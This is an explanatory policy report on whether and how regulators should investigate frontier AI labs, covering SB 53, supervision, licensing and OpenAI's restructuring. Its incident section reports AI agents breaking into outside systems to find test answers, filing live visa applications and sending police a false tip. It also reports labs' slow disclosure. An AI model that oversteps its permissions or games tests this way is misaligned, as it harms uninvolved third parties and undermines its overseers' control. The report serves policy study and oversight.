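# Should AI labs be investigated as public-interest institutions? Regulators' powers over frontier AI developers

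## What is a frontier AI lab, and what does it mean to investigate one?

A frontier AI lab, also called a frontier developer, is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their models write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little human help. The same general ability could help a customer, or someone who stole the model, design a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. The companies test for these dangers themselves, and most of what outsiders know about the results comes from documents the companies write.

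The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. On 24 August 2026 it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

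### Which companies count

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, so a narrow system that only searches for toxic molecules falls outside the definition, however dangerous it may be. The definition covers models that could have dangerous capabilities, not just those known to have them, because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their wording was too imprecise to serve as law.

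Legislators need a definition that a company can check in advance, and California's is based on computing power. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, usually called SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the heaviest duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

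*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that training compute is the wrong thing to measure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have escaped an earlier California bill that used the same 10^26 figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer entity-based regulation, in which the rules apply to the company that develops AI rather than to a particular model or use. The law would cover any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount.

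The group is small on either approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, each costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* gives a stricter count of three to six.

### From training to release

The developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Further training shapes how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities during training and again before release. The developer can release the model as a chatbot, offer it as a paid service that other companies' software can connect to, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

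Between training and release, a company often uses a model for its own work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this stage internal deployment. Restrictions tend to be looser than after release. Employees may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may allow it to read private code, change experimental code or start training runs. A model with that access can affect later models, including those the public will eventually use.

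After a model is released, the public can learn about it from user complaints, independent research, journalism and competitors' comparisons with their own models. But outsiders learn about training, pre-release testing and internal use only if the company tells them. Even after release, the company keeps the records of how customers use the model.

The hidden stages can last a long time. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, mentions this case. Of the 20 researchers interviewed who gave a clear view, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. One of them thought a lab might train a large model, never release it, and use it to produce the cheaper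 models that it sells. The models the public can examine may therefore lag behind those the lab is running.

Legal wording can widen this blind spot. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so developers do not have to publish a report on a new model while it stays in-house. Large developers must periodically send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public has no right to see these summaries.

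### What the labs write about themselves

Arguments about oversight often refer to a lab's *safety framework*, its own statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI calls its the *Preparedness Framework*, and Californian law uses the term "frontier AI framework". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks that existed at the end of 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve companies planned safeguards for released models. Nine named capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger precautions become necessary, and eight set out conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

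Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets a threshold for AI that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make chemical or biological weapons. For models that reach it, Anthropic commits to running filters that block dangerous exchanges, controlling who gets exemptions from the filters, and guarding the weights against theft. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and revises it often. The July 2026 version was the ninth since September 2023.

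A *system card* is a document that a lab publishes when it releases a particular model, describing the tests it ran, their results and the safeguards it added. In California, a system card can serve as the transparency report required by *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. To qualify, a large developer's card must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

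A *risk report* covers the company's models together and gives an overall judgement of the danger. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its released models and any internal model that it thinks poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. The report must explain why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's own specialists draft it, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. The company may then black out passages in the public version, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety.

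The lab writes all three documents, chooses most of the tests, and interprets the results. The documents can still be accurate, and a lab's staff are often the people best placed to write them, but readers have little to check them against.

### Five forms of scrutiny

In everyday speech, "investigating" a company can mean almost any kind of official attention. That attention can involve quite different legal powers, and much of the disagreement about AI labs is over which powers to use.

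| Form | Who starts it | What triggers it | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published disclosure | The company | A new model or a fixed date | Nothing if disclosure is voluntary; a penalty if a law requires it |
| Investigation | A public authority | A suspected violation or harm | A court can order the company to comply |
| Supervision | A public authority | No trigger: officials may ask at any time | Closer examination, then penalties or limits on the business |
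| Third-party audit | The company, by its own choice or under a legal duty | A fixed date or a condition set in advance | Nothing if the audit is voluntary; a penalty if a law requires it |
| Licensing | The company, by applying | A plan to release a model, or to train one | No licence, and so no release |

SB 53's transparency report is an example of *published disclosure*. The company decides how to word the report and may redact it, but must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later ask for it. A large developer that does not publish faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation under Business and Professions Code section 22757.15, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company in that class, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

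An *investigation* is an inquiry by an authority into whether a particular company broke a law or caused a particular harm. The FTC's subpoenas are an example, since the agency uses them to get information about potential consumer-protection violations. If a company ignores a subpoena, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce it, and a company that defies the court risks being held in contempt. This power is strong, but someone first has to suspect a violation or harm. Kwon and Casper raise this problem with a bill before the US Congress that would let regulators request code, data and model weights. They argue that regulators would already have to know which companies to look at, and would have no reason to look if a model were used only internally.

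*Supervision* does not require officials to suspect a company of wrongdoing. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines it as an arrangement in which officials can obtain non-public information outside the normal investigatory process and have discretion over what to do with it. Large banks are supervised this way. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight most important bank holding companies. They read internal reports and met staff, asking questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" A bank that seems to be withholding something can expect a deeper and more expensive examination. Wills suggests that AI supervisors might begin by spreading good safety practice from one lab to another, and go on to delay a release or require changes to a system if they found a serious risk.

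In a *third-party audit*, the examiner is neither the company nor the state. Anthropic's policy provides for a voluntary version. It applies when a risk report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research, and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge its conclusions. Anthropic will then give an almost complete copy to at least one outside reviewer, who publishes a critique. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, but Anthropic selects the reviewer, with the approval of a trust that has a role in its governance, and its board can change the policy. Compulsory audits need legislation. SB 53 once included independent audits starting in 2030, but the bill's sponsors dropped them to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

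*Licensing* requires a company to get approval before it goes ahead, whereas under the other arrangements in the table it may proceed until someone objects. In the US, for example, a drug company must submit trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, and cannot sell a new drug without approval. An applicant gains nothing by withholding data, because the product then stays off the market. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed licences for releasing frontier models, and possibly for developing them, among the options for governments. The campaign group ControlAI wants a system in which only developers that meet safety requirements can proceed.

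Real regimes mix these forms. Wills's version of supervision, for example, would ban anyone from training a model above a certain size without submitting to the supervisors, which is close to requiring a licence.

### Information asymmetry

*Information asymmetry* means that one party to a decision knows much more than the other. An AI company knows far more about its risks than the regulators, customers and legislators who must judge them. It knows which models exist, what they did in testing, what staff use them for and what has gone wrong. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight requires information that companies could be compelled to disclose only through oversight.

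People who agree on little else accept that this gap exists. California's legislature found that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient across developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who take no position on how strict the rules should be, think reducing uncertainty about the risks is arguably regulation's main task for now. Anthropic wants third parties eventually to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. The disagreement is over how to close the gap, because every method has drawbacks. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) weigh the risks and benefits of disclosing each kind of information, and Wills warns that a supervisor holding several labs' secrets would attract hackers.

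A lab may also be unable to answer an official's question even when it wants to, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, as Anderljung and colleagues stressed, and there is still no agreed way to measure how safe a model is. When the lab does have the answer, officials still have to find it. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues for the most intensive form of oversight, but it accepts that supervisors can never read everything and have to rely on material that the company's employees have sorted and summarised.

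## How much do AI labs disclose when nothing compels them?

In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software and sometimes the internet. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had acknowledged other cases in which their models entered systems without permission. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such events, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), and it is unclear whether state or European law required the labs to report these. The labs were therefore largely free to decide what to disclose, to whom and when.

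### Six incidents and their dates

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, its agents entered Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion themselves, and announced it on 16 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted them that day with a question about the attack, unaware that its own agents were behind it. Three days later, an alert led OpenAI's security team to strange activity on its own network. When the team asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face already had. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same event.

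Another OpenAI agent, which was researching medical spending, broke into a government website of statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company discovered the breach almost two months later, when it reviewed billions of past agent runs. It then emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. These details come from emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out day by day. The public had first heard of the breach from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*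 (2026).

The next two cases both happened in exercises hosted by Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for several labs. The exercises should have had no internet access but did. In some of them Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations, and in others Google's Gemini broke into those of three real companies. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it found its cases by searching the records of 141,006 test runs, starting two days after OpenAI's announcement. Google heard from Irregular, whose spokesperson said it had notified all the labs concerned in late July (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

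The last two cases involved no break-in. An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. The department processed none of them. In another test, a model sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic detected the tip and reported both episodes to the authorities itself, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

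| Incident (all 2026) | Happened | Lab found out | Lab told those affected | Public heard | From event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 11 days until OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | About 24 September | 14 weeks |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July (two of the three) | 30 July | 3–4 months for the earliest |
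| Google: three companies | May | Late July | By 18 September | 18 September | About 4 months |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | By October | By October | October | 4–5 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic: false police tip | July | Late September | Early October | 9 October | 2–3 months |

### Slow to notice, slow to tell

Each of these delays includes the time the lab took to notice and the time it then took to tell anyone. Anthropic took until late July to find its three break-ins, which went back to April, but then needed only three days to write to the organisations and three more to publish. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, and only after the fact. Sampling is a poor way to catch rare events. The three break-ins occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, so a random check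 of 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including even one of those six.

OpenAI was slow to act on the Medicare breach in Australia, taking almost eight weeks to notice it and another month to email Services Australia. The government was partly responsible for the final two weeks of the delay, because the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

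The Hugging Face case looks like the quickest of the six, but OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams saw agents using internet access that they should not have had. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

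A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened OpenAI's month of silence over Medicare, or the roughly seven weeks Google waited before going public. It would not have shortened the months before anyone at the labs noticed anything, because that delay depends on how closely a lab monitors its own models.

### What the labs volunteered

Much of what the companies published was detailed and unflattering. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gave a full account of the Hugging Face break-in, and the accompanying summary included the missed signals from May. By 29 July, almost four weeks before the EU AI Office sent its first formal requests, OpenAI had already promised a report in an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026). Its decision to publish therefore did not depend on those requests. The company also had the security firm CrowdStrike check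 its findings, and it let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate the models' behaviour and publish their own conclusions.

Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins even though the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed them. A month later it described problems that no outsider could have seen. In April it had frozen changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for about a month, and had flagged faults in more than 10% of the environments. It also admitted that some flawed environments had stayed in use because staff wrongly dismissed automated warnings about them.

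In September OpenAI began to disclose incidents under a standing procedure instead of case by case. It published the first six under it on 16 September, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). Four more followed in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of those four "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them. The company also apologised to Australia and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings with the government before finishing its internal investigation.

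First accounts were not always complete. Anthropic's July search missed a batch of records, which it found in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR. SecurityWeek reported that those records included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic disclosed it in September, about eight months after it happened.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the models themselves do not behave as their developers intended. By 31 August it blamed both, saying that the models had shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic deserves credit for revising its view in public, but readers had only the milder explanation for a month.

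### What came from journalists and victims

Google told the three companies that Gemini had broken into their systems, but it did not confirm the break-ins publicly until 18 September, the day the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. Anthropic and Meta had very similar incidents involving the same contractor. Anthropic published on 30 July and Meta discussed its own case in August, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Google's cases were not obviously worse than theirs. By Google's account, Gemini stopped each time it recognised that the target was real, whereas one of Anthropic's models carried on.

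In September the *Financial Times* revealed that Anthropic had withheld its Claude Mythos 5.1 model from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Such testing depends on the labs' consent, but when the institute gets access, it can publish what it finds. On 4 August it reported that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

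Some of the announcements came from victims, who were often angry about how long they had waited. Philadelphia's police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). Albanese also complained that OpenAI had taken too long (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

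In a letter on 10 August, members of the US Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for checking the network records. Anthropic's reply did not address the question, so a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office repeated it. If someone had seen the traffic and did nothing, the failure would be more serious than the one Anthropic described, in which neither company knew that the internet connection was open.

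### Scorecards for openness and kept promises

The incidents cover only a few months at a few companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures voluntary disclosure more systematically. Companies get one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy, covering topics such as the origin of training data, the computing power used and the monitoring of models after release. In the 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The leading labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored in the middle.

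Part of the fall reflects new indicators and newly added companies, so it does not prove that any particular lab became more secretive. The wide range of scores is more informative. IBM's result suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although IBM is not competing to build the most capable models and may have less to lose from disclosure. The index also measures openness rather than safety, so a lab could score well while documenting poor practice.

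Whether labs keep their promises is harder to measure. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including on outside testing and protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on public evidence that they had followed through. The average was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The researchers could give credit only for what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights.

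Someone scoring a lab can also make the opposite error and judge a promise kept when it was not. Anthropic promises in its safety framework to run filters against biological-weapons misuse. In a 2026 risk report, the company corrected an earlier one and acknowledged that safeguards had been missing on platforms used by its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anyone scoring Anthropic from public documents before that correction would probably have marked the filters as in place. Anthropic learned from an outside tip of a separate failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had gained access to models, including one of its most capable, and were using them outside their assigned work.

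### The incidents nobody can count

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about the summer's incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have found out otherwise. Hugging Face is a partial exception. It announced the attack five days before OpenAI did, although it took OpenAI to identify whose agents were responsible. The argument holds for most of the other cases. The organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and Services Australia began investigating only after it read OpenAI's email.

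The same facts count in the labs' favour. If victims rarely notice, a lab that says nothing is unlikely to be found out, yet Anthropic disclosed its incidents. Its motives may have been mixed. OpenAI had just admitted to something more dramatic, which made a smaller admission less damaging, and Anthropic's announcement listed ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Irregular also knew about the incidents, as did several of its other clients before long, so they might have become public anyway. The October disclosures are weaker evidence of what labs do when left alone, because by then the leading companies had signed a White House accord on controls and audits.

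A lab with many disclosed incidents is not necessarily more dangerous than a lab with none, because companies that search harder find more. For about seven weeks in August and September, Google had no such break-in on its public record, although its staff knew of three. A ranking of labs by published incidents during those weeks would have put Google near the top for safety.

The number of unpublished cases may be large. In late September OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour, according to an Axios report quoted by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Many of these may be trivial, but only the labs can tell which. The labs have no agreed standard for sorting them, and Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that voluntary transparency will be unreliable until one exists. For instance, when OpenAI calls an incident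 "critical", nobody can check whether another lab would describe the same event that way.

The published cases are also unlikely to be typical. All six in the table left traces on somebody else's computers, so at least one outsider might have noticed, complained or talked to a reporter. When an agent breaks its limits inside the lab, no outsider is there to see it. OpenAI's staff saw this happen in May, but the public learned of it three months later, in an account of a break-in that had already made the news. If the agents had never reached Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had much less reason to mention it.

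Compelling labs to report would not automatically reveal such cases. Hoefer points out that a candid report, which sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects its reports to end up in court has reason to write them cautiously, or to search its records less thoroughly. Matias and Zhang think New York's new AI law similarly gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strict standards for conflicts of interest.

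## In what sense could an AI lab be a public-interest institution?

Governments ask much more of some private organisations than of others. Unlike a furniture maker, an electricity company may have to justify its prices to a regulator, and a charity may have to show a state official that it spends its money on its stated purpose. People who call an AI lab a public-interest institution may mean that the public depends on it, that it has legally bound itself to a public purpose, or that its failures hurt people who never dealt with it. These claims rest on different facts and justify different powers.

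### Businesses on which the public depends

In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court upheld a state law that capped what Chicago's grain elevators could charge for storage. Nine firms controlled the city's fourteen elevators and agreed on prices every year, and much of the Midwest's grain had to pass through them on its way east. Chief Justice Morrison Waite, borrowing a phrase from the seventeenth-century English judge Matthew Hale, reasoned that owners who put their property to a use "affected with a public interest" must accept some public control over it. Justice Stephen Field objected in dissent that this put every business at the mercy of the legislature.

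For the next half-century the Court used the phrase to limit which businesses a state could regulate. It let Kansas regulate fire-insurance rates in 1914, but stopped New York from capping the mark-up on resold theatre tickets in 1927 because it did not count ticket-selling as a public-interest business. *Nebbia v. New York* (1934) removed that limit. Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, had undercut the state's minimum price for milk. The milk trade was neither a monopoly nor a public utility, yet the Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. Justice Owen Roberts wrote that there was no closed class of public-interest businesses, and that a state could regulate any industry if it had an adequate reason and did not act arbitrarily.

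A legislature therefore no longer has to show that a lab resembles a grain elevator before regulating it. The old tests are still relevant to whether it should regulate the lab. They are whether the service is a necessity, whether the seller has market power, and whether other businesses depend on the service.

The case that AI labs provide a necessary service is weak so far. OpenAI has 910 million weekly users, according to Moini's *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, but wide use doesn't show that people need the service. On 10 June 2025, an outage of about 12 hours took down ChatGPT and the service that connects OpenAI's models to other companies' software, breaking customer-service chatbots and helpdesk tools. A city that lost its water or power for that long would have faced an emergency. Moini forecasts that almost every company that uses electricity will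 also use a frontier model. If that happens, the labs would be providing a necessary service.

The argument about market power is more developed. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, treat AI as a stack of layers, from chips through cloud computing and models to applications, and find several of them highly concentrated. A company that dominates one layer can overcharge the businesses that build on it, or favour its own products over theirs. Sitaraman and Narechania (2023) argue in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that relying on a few suppliers can also threaten national security. Many of their remedies, such as keeping the owner of a bottleneck out of its customers' markets, come from railway and utility regulation. They also favour public options, which are government services offered alongside private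 ones.

Falling prices make it hard to see the labs themselves as monopolists. Stanford University's AI Index tracked the price of using models that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard knowledge test. Processing a million tokens (fragments of words) cost $20 in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024, and prices have kept falling since. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman acknowledged that DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm, had matched or beaten its large American rivals with a fraction of their resources, though he still favours antimonopoly rules.

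Chicago's grain elevator operators fixed their prices together, and farmers had few ways around them. By contrast, a business that dislikes one AI lab's terms can go to another lab, or run an open model about as good as the best models of several months ago. But a buyer who needs the most capable model, for instance to find security flaws before attackers do, has only a few sellers to choose from. The market for AI chips is more concentrated, but there the labs are customers.

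Labs come closest to meeting the test of dependence. Moini reports that more than a million organisations rely on OpenAI's technology, often in products they sell to others, so a fault at OpenAI can spread widely. Some of that fragility comes from outside the labs. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many companies, took down ChatGPT, Spotify and Canva.

Dependence on a lab's services would justify rules on reliability and fair access, such as common carriage, the duty to serve all customers on equal terms. It is a poor reason for inspecting a lab's tests for biological-weapons risk, because that risk would matter just as much if the lab had no customers.

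### Companies that bind themselves to a public purpose

A company can also take on a public duty through its choice of legal form. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, offers the public-benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its founding document, as Frazier (2025) explains in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*. This duty leaves directors a great deal of discretion, and only shareholders can sue them for neglecting the public benefit.

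Anthropic, a public-benefit corporation, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects some of Anthropic's directors and is meant to elect a majority eventually. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) cites Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, who thinks such structures will fail unless they include a power strong enough to counterbalance the chief executive. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Because Anthropic has never been a charity, no state official supervises its mission on the public's behalf.

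OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, capped its investors' returns and put the mission ahead of profit in its operating agreement. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors were leaving.

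### How two states used charity law on OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public-benefit corporation run the business alone, while the nonprofit funded work in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October, when news of the plan first came out. The people a charity is meant to help usually cannot sue to protect its mission, so the state acts for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes those people, in OpenAI's case, as "all of humanity". Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal.

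California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on a state charity-supervision law that covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions". By then the company had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, after talks with both attorneys general. After months of negotiation over the details, both officials agreed in late October not to object, on conditions.

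The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint the new company's directors, through a special class of shares. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is a much stricter duty than balancing the two. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.

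California bargained for OpenAI to stay in the state as well as for safety. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI keeps the company's headquarters there and mentions jobs and tax revenue. In the department's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed staying in California among the concessions he had won.

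Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring plan, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The company now has to put the mission before profit only on safety and security, and not, for instance, in its lobbying. Two-thirds of the shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The foundation holds 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time of the deal, and will receive more shares if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that this gives the foundation a reason to favour speed.

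The overlap between the two boards may matter more. Campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the deal, counted only two of the foundation's 11 directors who were not also on the company's board. The second of these, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline in the agreement. The other nine would have to check company decisions for which they share responsibility. One critic, Weissman, called the foundation's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Altman's dismissal is a counterexample, although his reinstatement supports Weissman's conclusion.

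### What the attorneys general can still inspect

The agreements give both states continuing rights to information, and California's are the more detailed.

| What OpenAI must provide | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with the company's senior staff | Quarterly, or more often if needed | California |
| Meetings with members of the foundation's mission committee | Twice a year | California |
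| A report on progress toward the mission | At least once a year | The public |
| Notice of a change in the company's control, mission or headquarters state, or of a cut in the foundation's rights | At least 21 days before the foundation consents | California |
| Notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority | In advance | California |
| Notice of significant changes in corporate governance | In advance | Delaware |

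OpenAI must use the meetings to give California "timely information about its operations". That wording is broad enough to cover safety testing, and officials can ask without suspecting a violation, so in that respect the arrangement resembles supervision. But the rights with fixed deadlines concern ownership and governance. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's published list of conditions requires OpenAI to report a safety incident or a planned release. California can hire experts at the foundation's expense only to review the transactions that need 21 days' notice, so the state would have to pay for an expert to examine a model's test results.

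The memorandum also leaves the state's older powers intact. Section 12588 of California's Government Code lets the attorney general investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes, and require people to appear and produce records. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that the company's engineering files fall outside a law about charities, because the foundation's committee is responsible for reviewing the safety of the company's models.

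The deal's first large test came less than nine months later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September 2026 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware also served one (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In November, California sued OpenAI over allegedly deceptive safety claims and risks to the public (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). The subpoenas suggest that regular meetings had not given officials all the documents they wanted.

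Charity law gave California and Delaware unusual influence over OpenAI because its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. It gives states no similar influence over Anthropic or over Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary corporation. Frazier also doubts that state attorneys general have the resources to oversee labs. He proposes a federal charter for frontier labs, under which a single authority such as Congress would approve each lab's corporate structure and fund the oversight. That would treat the labs alike, but it would also let one political body decide how every lab governs itself.

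### Harm to people outside the company

Hugging Face did not choose to take part in OpenAI's test. Several state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack on 4 August, in a letter published by the Iowa Department of Justice (2026). By 30 September OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models, such as bypassing security controls (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

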